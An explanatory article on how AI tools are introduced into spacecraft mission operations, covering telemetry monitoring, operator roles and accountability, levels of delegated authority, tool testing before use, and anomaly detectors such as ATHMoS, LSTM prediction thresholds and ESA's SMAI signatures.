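# AI in spacecraft mission operations: how uncertainty is shown to operators and who answers for decisions

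## How a spacecraft is flown and who makes the decisions

Mission operations means running a spacecraft after launch, which involves reading the data it sends down, keeping it healthy, planning what it does next and sending commands. ISO 14950, an international standard reissued in India as the Bureau of Indian Standards' *IS 18890* (2024), lists the aims as delivering the mission's data or services, doing routine housekeeping, recovering from problems on board and managing onboard resources. People do this from a control centre, and most of what they know about the spacecraft comes from telemetry, the measurements of its own state (temperatures, voltages, operating modes) that it transmits to the ground. An operator is a member of the flight control team who reads and judges this data and prepares or sends commands.

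Control centres have been adding AI to this work for more than a decade. Machine-learning programs search telemetry for odd behaviour, language-model assistants search mission documents and suggest actions, and other tools sort science data or draft plans. Usually a person still decides. That person has to know how far to trust the tool, and somebody has to answer for the result, even when the analysis runs faster than anyone can check it. Both problems are easier to understand with some knowledge of how a control team works without AI.

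### One temperature, from sensor to command

Thermostat T6073 on XMM-Newton, an X-ray observatory that the European Space Agency (ESA) launched in 1999, kept a temperature cycling between a lower and an upper threshold. In mid-May 2009, the upper threshold began to fall. The ordinary alarm system worked correctly but still took two months to raise an alarm. *Enhanced Telemetry Monitoring with Novelty Detection* (Martínez Heras and Donati, 2014) reprints the flight control team's account.

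Each reading starts as an electrical signal at a sensor. Onboard electronics turn it into a number and pack it with other readings, and the radio sends the packet to a ground station. ESA's *XMM-Newton at 20* explains that XMM-Newton has very little memory, so it stays in constant contact with Earth and sends its data down at once. Most spacecraft store their data until they can contact a station. The two GRACE Follow-On satellites, which measure the Earth's gravity field from low orbit, send theirs mainly to Ny-Ålesund on Spitsbergen (Snopek, Witkowski and Loew, 2025, *GRACE Follow-On Project Mission Operations Status*). They receive commands from two stations in Germany and one in Antarctica, and their control centre is in Oberpfaffenhofen, near Munich.

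On the ground, software first checks whether the number is usable. NASA's *SMOC Telemetry Requirements* call for a flag on every parameter that arrives in a damaged frame and another on "stale" values. Without the second flag, a console could show an old temperature as if it were current. The number then goes into an archive, which can grow very large. *Three (now four) years into operations for a satellite health monitoring system* (Del Moro, Lesch and colleagues, 2025) reports about 230 million new rows a day for a single mission at the German Space Operations Center (GSOC), with one row per parameter per time stamp.

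The out-of-limits check comes next. This fixed rule raises an alarm when a value leaves a preset range. A value that crosses a soft limit triggers a warning, and one that goes on to cross the hard limit outside it triggers an error that requires attention. Engineers can also make limits conditional, so that an instrument has one permitted range while observing and another on standby.

None of this caught the early signs of failure in thermostat T6073. By mid-July its two thresholds had moved so close together that the temperature oscillated in a narrow band. By the standard of a limit check, this was better than a healthy thermostat's behaviour. Then the thermostat failed to close on time, and the temperature fell to almost 22 degrees without triggering an alarm. After some normal cycles, the temperature reached 21.25 degrees on 13 July, crossing the limit, and the team saw the problem. Martínez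 Heras and Donati later ran a machine-learned detector over the same data, and it found the change in the data from two months before the alarm.

Limit checks have other weaknesses. Engineers set limits for only some parameters and have to keep adjusting them as the hardware ages. Some alarms are routine, such as those for one radio parameter that predictably goes out of limits at the start and end of every ground station pass. Limit checks can also miss a developing problem. On ESA's Venus Express in 2010, friction in a reaction wheel (a spinning wheel that turns the spacecraft) rose towards its limit without crossing it, and engineers noticed only because they were already watching the wheels.

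When an alarm goes off, an engineer looks at the value and decides whether it is an anomaly, meaning unexpected behaviour that needs an explanation, whether or not it is harmful. The operations team for SMOS, an ESA satellite that measures soil moisture and ocean salinity, records out-of-limits values and anomalies separately in its weekly reports. ESA's *FOS Report for week 13* (2013) lists unforeseen out-of-limits values in an appendix but no onboard anomalies. If there is an anomaly, the team opens a report and starts looking for causes. At GSOC, Del Moro and colleagues have built a tool that plots recent commands alongside the telemetry, since a command is often the explanation, and lets engineers add comments and link a detection to an existing anomaly report.

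Faults that engineers foresaw have a written procedure. *Configuration check after thermal control loop failure* (Picallo, 2010) gives 23 pages of checks for when a heater circuit on Herschel, an ESA infrared telescope, no longer holds its temperature. Onboard software detects the fault first and sends down an event packet. If the team has enabled the automatic response, the software also switches to the spare heater group and marks the original as failed. The operator then confirms that the packet arrived, reads off which of nine heater groups it concerns, and verifies the status of each heater in that group. The packet identifies the circuit that went out of range but not which limit it crossed. If the failed group included a decontamination heater, the spare stays off after the automatic switch until somebody on the ground decides to resume decontamination and commands it.

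### The people in the control room

ESA describes the jobs in *Who does what at ESA Mission Control?* Spacecraft operations engineers, whom other centres call subsystem engineers, each know one part of the spacecraft in detail, such as its power supply or thermal control, and write the procedures. Spacecraft controllers carry out the procedures, and one is on duty whenever the spacecraft is in use. Above them, the spacecraft operations manager is responsible for flight operations in orbit and for the related team, procedures and databases. During launch and other critical phases, a flight operations director takes charge of the whole mission control team. According to ESA's *ESOC Main Control Room diagramme* (2009), the director also conducts the roll call before launch, in which every team answers go or no-go.

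Flight dynamics specialists work out where the spacecraft is, where it is heading and which way it points, and they design its manoeuvres. The science team decides what to observe. *The Carruthers Mission Concept and Performance* (2026) describes how observations are planned on Carruthers, a NASA observatory that images the hydrogen around the Earth from a point about 1.5 million kilometres towards the Sun. Scientists in Illinois write the observing plan, and the control centre in Berkeley checks it against the spacecraft's constraints while turning it into commands.

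Crewed flight needs far more people. McTigue, Parisi and colleagues count over 80 experts in 22 console disciplines ready to respond to an anomaly on the International Space Station, with more than 600 years of combined console experience (*Extreme Problem Solving*). Engineers in NASA's Mission Evaluation Room support them by troubleshooting the hard cases, using historical data and their own memory of the hardware. The station had 67 high-priority anomalies from 2002 to 2019, 18 of which were subsystem incidents that needed urgent diagnosis.

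A command is usually approved long before anyone sends it. The signature page of the *Herschel Flight Operations Plan* (2011), from ESOC, ESA's operations centre in Darmstadt, lists the flight control team as the group that prepared the plan, one manager who approves it, and others who authorise it, including the project manager at the company that built the telescope. A controller who runs a step from an approved plan is using delegated authority, which is permission, given in advance and within stated bounds, to act without asking again. A command outside the plan needs a new decision. Under ESA's job definitions, the spacecraft operations manager makes that decision, or the flight operations director does in a critical phase.

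A flight rule is also a decision that the team makes ahead of time, with the right specialists present, about what to do in a given situation or what never to do. ESOC's *INTEGRAL Flight Operations Plan* (2003), for a gamma-ray observatory, includes a book of "Mission Rules", and its September 2002 change record shows that the flight director supplied revisions and the spacecraft operations manager approved them. A typical rule would be the Carruthers operating constraint that sunlight must be kept off one face of the spacecraft, except during one kind of calibration, to limit heat reaching the camera. In *ESA Mission Operations*, Hübner (2014) advises students to take the same approach by planning before they execute, always applying procedures, and never working by trial and error.

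### Contact periods, signal delay and safe mode

Carruthers gets about twelve hours of downlink a week through NASA's Deep Space Network, or 7% of the time. For the rest of the week nobody is watching, and the spacecraft runs a stored list of timed commands. Controllers look at the telemetry during contacts. Afterwards, automated tools check limits and trends and alert an on-call operator if they find a problem.

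Distance delays communication regardless of how contacts are scheduled. A signal from Carruthers takes about five seconds to reach Earth, which hardly matters. A signal from Mars can take up to 20 minutes, so a crew that reports a fault there may wait 40 minutes for advice, plus the time people on Earth need to work out what to recommend.

Spacecraft therefore carry fault protection, onboard software that detects a dangerous condition and responds without waiting for the ground. Herschel's heater switch is a small example, and a larger one is safe mode, a minimal state that keeps the spacecraft powered and stable while people work out what happened. If a value on Carruthers passes a critical limit, the spacecraft first turns to face the Sun and rolls slowly. If that is not enough, it enters safe mode and powers down its instrument. Berkeley trains its controllers as first responders, who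 either put the observatory into a safe configuration before any detailed investigation or restore communications so that they can download the stored record of the anomaly.

Safe mode reduces observing time, and it works only when waiting does no harm. McTigue and colleagues ask what would have happened to Apollo 13 on a seven-month journey from Earth, where the crew could not simply stabilise the vehicle and return home.

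Engineers describe the person's role in such arrangements as *in the loop* or *on the loop*. A person in the loop approves each action before it happens. *SatMend* (2026), a paper on automated software repair in satellites, describes an assistant of this type that Campanelli and Hiebl built with a language model for a simulated satellite control centre. The assistant can retrieve documents, analyse telemetry and prepare commands, but an operator has to confirm each command before it runs. A person on the loop supervises a system that acts within set bounds, and can override it. *Space AI* (2025) recommends a version of this in which onboard software handles frequent, well-understood faults and passes ambiguous ones to the ground. A supervisor who is out of contact for most of the week has few chances to override the system. On Carruthers, people control safe mode mainly through the limits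 that engineers chose beforehand.

### Engineering telemetry and science data

The temperature of T6073 is engineering telemetry, or housekeeping data, which describes the condition of the spacecraft. Science data are the measurements that the mission exists to make. The two are often separated soon after they reach the ground. *Mission Operations System and Mission Phases*, from the German geosciences research centre GFZ, explains that the operations system on GRACE Follow-On monitors the satellites, does the first processing and passes the data on. Two American institutes and GFZ then share the work of producing the science results. According to GFZ's *Science Data System*, this lets them compare products and back each other up.

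Mistakes have different consequences on the two sides. If the Carruthers scientists calibrate an image wrongly, their map of hydrogen is wrong, possibly for months, but they can reprocess the archived raw data. They cannot recover an observation that the spacecraft never made, or raw data that somebody deleted.

A wrong or late engineering decision can permanently damage a spacecraft. On XMM-Newton, friction in reaction wheel 1 built up before the flight control team recognised it. The team later judged that earlier detection, followed by earlier relubrication, could have saved the wheel, although they made this judgement in hindsight, from a test in which the engineers already knew what to look for. Acting too quickly can also cause problems. A false alarm, meaning an alert with no operationally relevant anomaly behind it, wastes engineers' time, and an unnecessary safe mode interrupts the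 science.

### Being unsure, and being responsible

The wheel and the thermostat also show two reasons why an operator can be unsure. One is measurement noise. Sensor readings scatter around the true value, and Schlag, Schefels and Helmsauer (2023), in *Applying Machine Learning to Routine Satellite Ground Segment Operations*, note that the scatter can grow as a satellite's hardware degrades. Taking more readings reduces this uncertainty. If readings of a steady temperature have independent errors with standard deviation σ, the average of *n* readings has a standard deviation of σ/√*n*, so averaging sixteen readings reduces a standard deviation of 0.4 degrees to 0.1 degrees.

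The other reason is lack of knowledge. XMM-Newton's engineers could see that the torque of wheel 1 was rising, but they did not know why. They suspected that the cage inside the bearing had become unstable for lack of lubricant, partly because the manufacturer had suggested the same cause for a similar fault on Rosetta, another ESA spacecraft. Averaging a thousand more torque readings would have given them a better figure for the torque but no new information about the lubricant. They needed a different kind of evidence for that, such as the comparison with Rosetta. Statisticians call this kind of uncertainty epistemic and the first kind aleatoric. An operator who sees only "70%" on a screen cannot tell which kind is behind it, or whether collecting more data would help.

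"Responsibility" also needs careful definition, because people use the word for several things. In the narrow sense, it means having a task and the authority to do it. A controller is responsible for sending the right command, and an engineer for writing a correct procedure. Accountability is the duty to explain a decision and answer for it afterwards. Legal liability is the duty to pay for damage, and it can fall on a company or state whose staff had no part in the decision. Suppose a controller follows an approved procedure exactly, but the procedure contains a wrong value and a heater burns out. The controller did the job properly, and the engineer who wrote the value and the manager who approved it are accountable for the error. Software can take over tasks in this chain, including choosing the value, but it cannot answer to a review board, so the team has to decide beforehand which person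 will.

### Too much telemetry for the people available

All of this depends on someone having time to look at the data. Each GRACE Follow-On satellite has about 80,000 housekeeping parameters, according to Helmsauer, Del Moro and colleagues (2025), in *AI-based Novelty Detection in Space Operations*. An engineer who spent one second on each would need about 22 hours for one of the two satellites. This somewhat overstates the task, since Schlag and colleagues point out that the satellites do not transmit all of these parameters continuously. However, no team reads even the continuously transmitted ones by eye.

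The number of spacecraft is growing. The main aim of the AI programme at ESA's operations centre is to operate twice as many missions by 2030, according to *Artificial Intelligence for mission operations automation roadmap* (De Canio, Ntagiou and colleagues, 2025).

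## Choosing which work to give an AI tool and testing it there

To reach that target, ESA's operations centre wants software to take over some of its operators' work. Some mistakes in that work are far more serious than others. A search tool that returns the wrong page of a manual wastes a few minutes, but software that fires a thruster at the wrong moment can set a spacecraft tumbling. A team has to decide how much authority to give a tool and then test it in that role.

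### From retrieving to commanding

A tool has the least authority when it only retrieves the procedure, old anomaly report or stretch of telemetry that an operator asked for. It has a little more when it warns operators about data that need attention, and more again when it diagnoses a problem by proposing a cause. At the next level, it recommends a response to the problem or a schedule for next week, and a person accepts or rejects the recommendation. A tool has the most authority when it commands the spacecraft without anyone approving its output first.

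Ladders of this kind predate modern AI. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), a scheme for rating the risk of AI systems that organisations build for themselves, traces them to a ten-level scale Sheridan and Verplank devised for remotely controlled undersea vehicles. Spaceflight had an example from the top of the ladder by the late 1990s, in a flight test that *Space AI* describes as a milestone. An onboard system planned its activities from high-level goals, diagnosed deliberately injected faults and reconfigured the spacecraft without continuous control from the ground.

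A tool's place on the ladder depends on what the team permits it to do, which may be much less than the software can do. *Separating Capability from Permission* (2026) bases a five-level scale on this distinction. Campanelli and Hiebl's assistant prepares commands but only recommends them, because an operator has to confirm each one. Without that confirmation step, the same model would be issuing commands itself.

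*Empowering All-in-Loop Health Management of Spacecraft Power System in the Mega-Constellation Era* (2026) describes SpaceHMchat, an assistant for looking after spacecraft power systems. Its developers kept it in a copilot's role, partly because of "non-transferable responsibility" in aerospace. They foresee full automation only if language models surpass people at the work and someone settles who is responsible for the outcome.

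The ladder is a rough guide to danger, however. If a search tool returns an outdated procedure and a hurried controller runs it, the spacecraft receives wrong commands even though the tool had no authority to send any.

### Which tasks suit a tool

Operators can usually switch off a heater they turned on by mistake, but they cannot recover spent propellant. *Separating Capability from Permission* therefore attaches a condition to its middle level, where software carries out multi-step tasks under supervision. A person must approve an action, the action must be reversible, or the software must have some way of limiting the harm. On a spacecraft, reversibility also depends on the radio link. A turn is easy to reverse unless it points the antenna away from the Earth, because the team may then be unable to send the command to undo it.

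The time available for review also matters. Engineers can check everything in a plan that is due next week. But if a decision is due in ten seconds and the signal takes twelve to arrive, human approval is impossible, and the team has to either delegate authority in advance or give up the action.

A tool is also much safer where people can check its answer another way. *Satellite Intelligence* (2026), a paper on AI in low-orbit constellations, recommends three stages for commands proposed by language models. The model proposes a sequence, conventional programs test whether it is physically feasible, and flight software or a ground operator gives the final authorisation. Authorisation follows safety classes that engineers set beforehand, so the model does not determine how risky its own proposal is. The paper also recommends running the sequence through an isolated simulation before sending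 it.

Such checks work well for orbits, radio links and pointing, where the physics is known. They work less well for diagnosis. For example, no standard calculation could have confirmed that poor lubrication caused the friction in XMM-Newton's reaction wheel. Even when a check shows that a command is feasible, it may still be the wrong command to send.

The harm from a missed fault depends mostly on what other checks are in place. Suppose a new detector had overlooked the failing thermostat on XMM-Newton. The ordinary limit alarm would still have gone off in July 2009, and the team would have been no worse off than without the detector. The same miss would have been serious if the engineers had already removed the alarm because they trusted the detector, or had stopped looking at the plots.

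### Lunar Flashlight's thrusters

These considerations can conflict, as they did on Lunar Flashlight, a small satellite that NASA launched in December 2022 to test a new propulsion system and look for ice at the Moon's south pole. Students at Georgia Tech operated it. Debris in the fuel lines, probably titanium shards from a 3D-printed part, soon made the four thrusters unpredictable. Firing one thruster alone created a twisting force that could push the reaction wheels to their limit within seconds. To keep the effect of this force from building up, the team rotated the spacecraft once a minute during a burn and started the burn within a second of the right point in the rotation.

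While one thruster was still predictable, the operators could write the whole burn in advance, and several 20-minute burns succeeded without ground control. Once that thruster became erratic too, somebody had to respond during the burn. The team built a program called SMARTS that followed the rotation, calculated each burn and prepared the commands, but an operator had to approve every transmission. One reason to require human approval is that a burn uses up propellant, but a failing burn needs a response within seconds, and the signal delay in flight ranged from 4 to 30 seconds.

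Starr, Lightsey and Feigh (2025), in *Work Models that Compute*, simulated this manoeuvre under two divisions of work. In one, people on the ground made the decisions much as they had in flight, with a signal delay of 12 seconds each way. In the other, the spacecraft did everything. In both, the thruster lost most of its thrust after five minutes, failed completely once the burn stopped, and partly recovered when the fuel pump ran in reverse.

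In the ground-controlled version, the burn lasted two minutes at normal thrust and one minute at abnormal thrust, and time ran out with only half of the leftover spin momentum removed. In the autonomous version, burns at normal thrust totaled more than six minutes, including a second main burn, and the spacecraft returned to its original momentum.

Starr and colleagues call the result unsurprising, and its direction is easy to believe, but its size depends heavily on the durations they assumed. Their assumed times for five of the steps (checking for excess momentum, stopping the burn, deciding whether to reverse the pump, reversing it and updating the thrust estimate) total 95 seconds under ground control and 8 seconds on board, not counting signal delay. They matched the ground times to videos of the real operation. Nobody could time the onboard version, because Lunar Flashlight lacked the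 accelerometer and branching command sequences needed to run it.

The model also left out the operators' checks of each burn before transmission, so real ground control would have been slower than in the simulation. The simulated spacecraft performed every action perfectly, which is a bigger limitation for anyone deciding whether to delegate. The study therefore estimates the harm caused by delay, but not the risk of a wrong decision on board. Starr and colleagues also did not simulate a compromise, such as letting the spacecraft stop a bad burn by itself while people decide whether to start another.

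### What ESA has put into use

ESA's operations centre began its AI roadmap in 2021. More than 70 of its specialists, with help from industry, started from the "pain points" in their work and selected 14 uses of AI for their expected impact and technical feasibility. By May 2025, according to De Canio and colleagues, ESA and European companies had developed tools for nine of them, though five of the nine were still under further development. Work on two more uses had just begun, and the last three were waiting for funding. The centre's telemetry-monitoring suite and incident assistant were in operation as beta products.

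The most widely used tool is OCAI, the Operations CompAnIon, which retrieves documents and data. *Bridging ESA Innovations with Commercial Space Operations* (Madhogaria, Nidugala and colleagues, 2025) lists its sources as telemetry and command archives, procedures, anomaly reports, manuals and logs. A slide from XMM-Newton's operations team describes it as "ESOC google on all systems". An early ESA web page reported six missions using it, and a later one, the *A²I Roadmap*, reported ten. By May 2025, 14 missions were using it, and De Canio and colleagues report an adoption rate above 50% across the centre's missions.

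The XMM-Newton planning tool has more authority, because it recommends a plan. Every week, flight dynamics engineers produce schedule files that fit the scientists' requests around the available ground stations. Old scripts used to do part of the job, and the engineers searched logs, diagrams and files for errors. *Automation of flight dynamics planning for ESA's XMM-Newton* (De Canio, Salor Moral et al., 2024) describes a replacement that combines ordinary automation with an AI module for planning the spacecraft's turns. The engineers now oversee the process and intervene only when necessary.

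This is a sensible job for such a tool because the team has days to check the plan and can easily calculate the geometry of a turn independently. The spacecraft has little automation of its own, as ESA's *XMM Newton operations* explains, and carries no long timeline of stored commands, so a team in constant contact with it has a chance to stop a bad plan partway through.

The roadmap paper reports that the tool cut the time spent on repetitive tasks by a factor of three to seven. The saving over the whole job is smaller. If repetitive tasks had filled half of an engineer's planning week, the tool would shorten the week by 33% to 43%.

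These figures come from the organisation that developed the tools, and they are hard to interpret. De Canio and colleagues report that ESA measures the impact of every application and that the results have exceeded the original business case. Their roadmap paper does not explain how the tasks were timed, how many weeks the comparison covers or how often a mission must use OCAI to count as an adopter. It also gives no error rates from before and after the change.

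It is also unclear how much AI contributed to the time saved on XMM-Newton, since the tool is partly conventional software. The mission was automating its work long before the roadmap existed. Kirsch (2024), in slides for an instrument meeting, shows how ESA merged the controller teams of XMM-Newton and two other missions between 2008 and 2018, reducing 21 controllers to six. The same slides list the planning automation as done, which is good evidence that the mission uses the tool. But Kirsch also co-wrote the 2024 paper about the tool, so the slides are not an independent check on the time saved.

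*Innovating Space Operations with AI* (Policella, Martinez and colleagues, 2025) lists the success measures planned for each of four tools in a project that ESA ran with the German control centre. Time saved, number of users and ease of use appear repeatedly. Only the list for the tool that predicts maintenance needs at ground stations includes prediction accuracy. The list for the telemetry anomaly tool does not include missed anomalies. The project does test its incident assistant separately, on a standard set of questions.

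In September 2026, ESA signed a letter of intent with Mistral, a French AI company (ESA, 2026). They will explore tools that automate repetitive tasks, make knowledge easier to find and support "human-led technical decision-making". The announcement contains no newer figures for adoption or time saved.

### Testing a tool before relying on it

The safest first test uses old data. In a replay, the team feeds the tool past telemetry in the order it arrived and compares the output with what happened. Policella and colleagues did this for the atomic clocks at two of ESA's deep-space ground stations, using data from 2019 to 2024 and checking the results against maintenance tickets and the manufacturer's reports. The tool detected several real problems, on average a week early, and one that the clock team had not noticed at the time.

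Replay results tend to look better than later performance because developers know about the old faults while building the tool and may adjust it until it finds them. They can prevent this by setting some faults aside and using them only for the final test. The historical record is also incomplete. Operators had not noticed the clock problem at the time, so scoring the tool strictly against the tickets would have counted that detection as a false alarm.

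The next step is shadow mode, in which the tool runs on live data but nobody acts on its output. Live data arrive with gaps and delays, and nobody can tune the tool to faults that have not happened yet. Operators should not see the output during this period, because it could influence the judgements the team will later compare it with. Policella and colleagues plan to measure the maintenance tool's accuracy in shadow mode "until trust is achieved", but they do not specify a threshold. A team that sets criteria beforehand, such as six months with no missed fault and at most two false alarms a week, will find it harder to justify accepting a mediocre tool.

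Few faults are likely to occur during six months in shadow mode, so the team also has to introduce some in a simulator. Without telling the people running the tool, an engineer blocks a simulated thruster or lets a simulated battery degrade, then records whether the tool reacts and how quickly. If the tool proposes commands, the team can run them in the simulator to see their effects.

In parallel running, the operators now see the tool's output and may act on it, but they also continue to do the whole job the old way. The work takes longer than before until the parallel running ends. This method is most informative for frequent tasks. A weekly schedule, for example, gives about 50 comparisons a year between the tool's plan and the engineers' own.

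After that, the team can release the tool for a limited job. ESA put its telemetry forecasting tool on one mission and its root-cause assistant on two before planning to extend them. Kirsch's slides describe XMM-Newton's ground automation as incremental. In mid-2024 the mission's team had automated recovery from an onboard computer reset, was still automating the refilling of the propellant tanks, and had only planned the automatic restart of instruments after certain unusual events.

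Before release, the team should also write down what would make it withdraw the tool. Two obvious reasons are a fault that the tool missed but an older alarm caught, and a rate of false alarms above an agreed level. If the equipment changes, the tool should at least go back to shadow mode. In 2013, XMM-Newton began steering with four reaction wheels instead of three, which cut its fuel consumption by more than half. A model that had learned normal wheel speeds or fuel use from earlier data would have been wrong from that day on. Policella and colleagues had the same problem in 2024, when ESA replaced the clock systems at several stations and it became difficult to extrapolate from the old data.

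Withdrawing the tool also requires a fallback. Six controllers cannot do by hand everything that 21 used to do, so the fallback has to be a procedure that the present team can run and has practised.

### What 30 caught faults prove

Suppose that a detector has been through all these tests and has caught 30 known faults out of 30. It is tempting to conclude that it misses almost nothing. But if the detector misses each fault with probability *m*, independently of the others, its chance of catching all 30 is (1 − *m*)³⁰. The usual 95% upper limit is the value of *m* at which this chance falls to 5%:

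(1 − *m*)³⁰ = 0.05, so *m* = 1 − 0.05^(1/30) ≈ 0.095

A detector that misses nearly one fault in ten would still catch all 30 faults in about one test out of twenty. A perfect score therefore rules out miss rates above about 10% at 95% confidence, but not lower ones. After *n* faults without a miss, the upper limit on the miss rate is roughly 3/*n*. One miss among the 30 would raise the limit to about 15%.

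| Faults tested, all caught | Upper limit on the miss rate (95% confidence) |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 18 | 15% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 299 | 1% |
| 2,995 | 0.1% |

Serious faults are too rare to fill the lower rows. The 18 urgent subsystem incidents that McTigue and colleagues counted on the International Space Station amount to about one a year. Even if a tool had caught all 18, its true miss rate could be as high as 15%. Showing a rate below 1% would take about 300 years of station operations. False alarms are much easier to measure, since every quiet day provides more evidence.

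The evidence is usually weaker than the table suggests, because the calculation assumes that the faults are independent and typical of future ones. Thirty recurrences of the same radio glitch are little more than one test. Pooling faults from several missions gives a larger sample, but this helps only if the tool performs similarly on all of them, and De Canio and colleagues found that each mission has "its own peculiarities". The calculation also cannot include faults that both the tool and the engineers missed.

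A simulator can quickly produce 299 faults, which makes up for the shortage of real ones, but the resulting 1% limit applies only to faults like those simulated. Suppose that 80% of real faults are of this kind, and that the tool misses 1% of them but half of the rest. Its overall miss rate is then 0.8 × 0.01 + 0.2 × 0.5, or about 11%. More simulated runs would hardly change this figure, because almost all of it comes from faults that nobody thought to simulate. Lunar Flashlight's thruster faults, for example, would have been hard to anticipate, since a thruster might work well for weeks and then stop, or suddenly recover.

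Simulated data can also be too clean. During a real burn on Lunar Flashlight, the wheel speeds oscillated slightly from the start because the thrust differed from the estimate. In Starr and colleagues' simulation, the oscillations were close to zero because the model always had the exact thrust. A detector trained only on the simulation might have raised an alarm during a healthy burn. FBK's *SYNDAQ* describes a project, under an ESA call, to find out where synthetic data would improve AI tools across a space mission and to test prototypes on existing applications.

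Simulated faults are still useful for exposing a bad tool. If a detector misses five of 30 simple simulated faults, the team can reject it without waiting years for real faults. A perfect score is weaker evidence for accepting a detector than a poor score is for rejecting it, and a team with no better evidence should leave the old limit checks switched on.

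## Turning telemetry into warnings

A novelty detector compares telemetry with the spacecraft's own past data, so it can warn about a value well inside its limits, which a limit check would not flag. Its novelty score measures how much a stretch of telemetry differs from that past data. A high score does not prove that anything is wrong, because a planned manoeuvre can look as unusual as a failing heater.

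The German Space Operations Center has run such a detector, ATHMoS (the Automated Telemetry Health Monitoring System), since 2022. It analyses more than 1,000 parameters from two radar satellites, TerraSAR-X and TanDEM-X. Helmsauer and colleagues describe how it works and what the centre learned in the first three years.

### How ATHMoS works

The program first cleans the data by discarding periods with gaps and interpolating the remaining readings to space them evenly in time. Then it sorts the parameters by type, since an on/off switch needs different treatment from a temperature. For continuous parameters such as temperatures, it also makes a smoothed copy of the readings and treats the difference between the raw and smoothed values as noise.

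Next, the program cuts the data into 1.5-hour windows, each about as long as one low Earth orbit, with a new window starting every 30 minutes. It reduces each window to a feature vector, a short list of numbers that summarise how the parameter behaved. At 48 windows a day, a year of data gives about 17,500 vectors per parameter.

These vectors define normal behaviour. Because nobody has labelled them, they may include old faults, so a clustering program removes the obvious outliers before training. ATHMoS then builds two models. One covers the past year, including seasonal changes, and each week it adds the latest week of data and drops the oldest. The other covers the past month and moves forward by a day every night.

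When new data arrive, ATHMoS compares each vector with its nearest neighbours in both models and calculates two novelty scores. The scoring algorithm is called Outlier Probability Via Intrinsic Dimension, which is slightly misleading because the score measures distance from learned behaviour. A score of 0.9 would not mean a 90% chance of a fault.

ATHMoS gives high priority only to sustained deviations, so a single high score is not enough. Each moment falls into three overlapping windows, and a real change will often raise the score in neighbouring windows too. Requiring a sustained deviation removes many false alarms, but a very brief fault may get a lower priority than it deserves.

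The program analyzes archived data once a day, so a warning may arrive a day after the event. That is soon enough for a slow problem like XMM-Newton's failing thermostat. Operators still rely on limit checks and onboard fault protection for faults that need a response within minutes.

### What three years of use taught

Some of the early false alarms came from the smoothing. ATHMoS originally smoothed data with a Fourier transform, which represents a signal as a sum of waves. This worked for noisy parameters but distorted clean, regular ones such as the satellite's position, especially at the edges of the analysed period. It also spread anomalies over time, so when the developers inserted artificial ones, ATHMoS flagged a much longer period than the anomaly had lasted. An engineer looking for a command that might have caused the problem would have searched too wide a range of times.

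The developers switched to Savitzky-Golay smoothing, which fits a simple curve to a few neighbouring readings at a time, so an odd reading affects only the smoothed values near it. Helmsauer and colleagues report that this almost eliminated the false detections at the edges without harming detection in noisy parameters.

Counters caused another problem because ATHMoS had been smoothing them like temperatures, although they rise steadily and may then reset to zero. It now treats counters as a separate type and measures the smallest and largest jumps between consecutive readings and how long the value stays constant. Total fuel consumption should never fall, but sensor noise makes the readings fluctuate, so it needed a looser version of this method. On/off parameters still caused many false alarms in 2025 because many change too rarely for a 1.5-hour window to show what is normal. The developers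 planned to use 24-hour windows for them.

Helmsauer and colleagues write that ATHMoS found all relevant anomalies in the period they analysed, but they do not give the number of anomalies, the length of the period or the total number of false alarms. If there were ten anomalies, finding all of them would still be compatible with a miss rate of up to 26%. The claim is encouraging, but another control centre could not use it to estimate how many faults ATHMoS would miss or how much work its false alarms would create.

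### Predicting the next value

Another way to find unusual behaviour is to predict each reading and look for large errors. *Detecting Spacecraft Anomalies Using LSTMs and Nonparametric Dynamic Thresholding* (Hundman, Constantinou and colleagues, 2018) describes how a team at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory did this. They trained a small neural network for each telemetry channel to predict the next value from the channel's recent values and the commands sent to the spacecraft.

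A fixed error threshold would not suit hundreds of different channels, so the program sets a new one for each batch of data. It smooths the recent prediction errors, calculates their mean μ and standard deviation σ, and tries thresholds of the form

ε = μ + *z*σ, with *z* between 2.5 and 10.

For each candidate, it removes all errors above ε and calculates how far the mean and standard deviation fall (Δμ and Δσ). It then chooses the threshold with the highest value of

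(Δμ/μ + Δσ/σ) / (*a* + *s*²),

where *a* is the number of errors above the threshold and *s* is the number of separate sequences they form. The top of the fraction is large when removing a few huge errors makes the rest look calm. The bottom penalises a threshold that flags many readings or many separate events.

A pruning step then removes warnings that barely stand out. In one example, the two largest errors were 0.01396 and 0.01072, and the largest error below the threshold was 0.00994. The values drop by 23% from the first to the second and by 7% from the second to the third. With a minimum drop of 10%, the program keeps the first warning and discards the second.

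Hundman and colleagues tested the method on 105 anomalies from the Mars rover Curiosity and SMAP, a satellite that measures soil moisture. It found 80% of them, and 87.5% of its alerts were correct. Without pruning, it found 85%, but only 49% of its alerts were correct. It found 90% of the anomalies that a good limit check might also have caught and 69% of those that were unusual only in context.

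The test understated how common false alarms would be in practice, because it used only channels with a known anomaly and only about five days of data around each one. In a pilot on SMAP, the system monitored over 700 channels and found several confirmed anomalies, but false alarms remained a major obstacle. Having to investigate even a couple of them could discourage engineers.

### Letting operators describe the fault

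SMAI, ESA's telemetry-monitoring suite, instead uses signatures written by operators to detect faults that the team already knows. A signature is a set of conditions that together identify a fault or a normal event. According to Policella and colleagues, the conditions can include onboard events, commands and telemetry ranges, and the operator can require that something did not happen. For example, a signature could match when an event packet reports that a unit was reconfigured but no one sent a command to reconfigure it, which would mean that the spacecraft made the change by itself.

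The operator can run a new signature over old data to see when the same thing happened before, then have SMAI check new data as they arrive. SMAI waits until the data are complete, because a command missing from the archive might otherwise look like one that nobody sent.

When behaviour is hard to express as a range, an operator can supply an example, and a pattern-matching program looks for similar shapes in one parameter or similar relationships between several. Another program compares the data before each match with data from unrelated periods and suggests other parameters that may be involved. These suggestions are only correlations, so an engineer still has to work out the cause.

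The three designs can detect different faults. The table is based on how each design works, because nobody has published a test of all three on the same data.

| Fault | ATHMoS | Prediction error | Written signature |
|---|---|---|---|
| New behaviour in one parameter, inside its limits | Yes, if it lasts | Yes, if recent values and commands do not predict it | No |
| Slow drift over months | Sometimes, but retraining may absorb it | Unlikely, because the predictions follow the drift | Only if somebody has described the drift |
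| Two parameters that look normal separately but no longer move together | No | No | Yes, if an operator has supplied the pattern |
| A change that nobody commanded | Only if it looks unusual in one parameter | Sometimes | Yes, if an operator has written the signature |
| A known fault that keeps returning | Less likely if it is in the training data | Less likely if it is in the training data | Yes |

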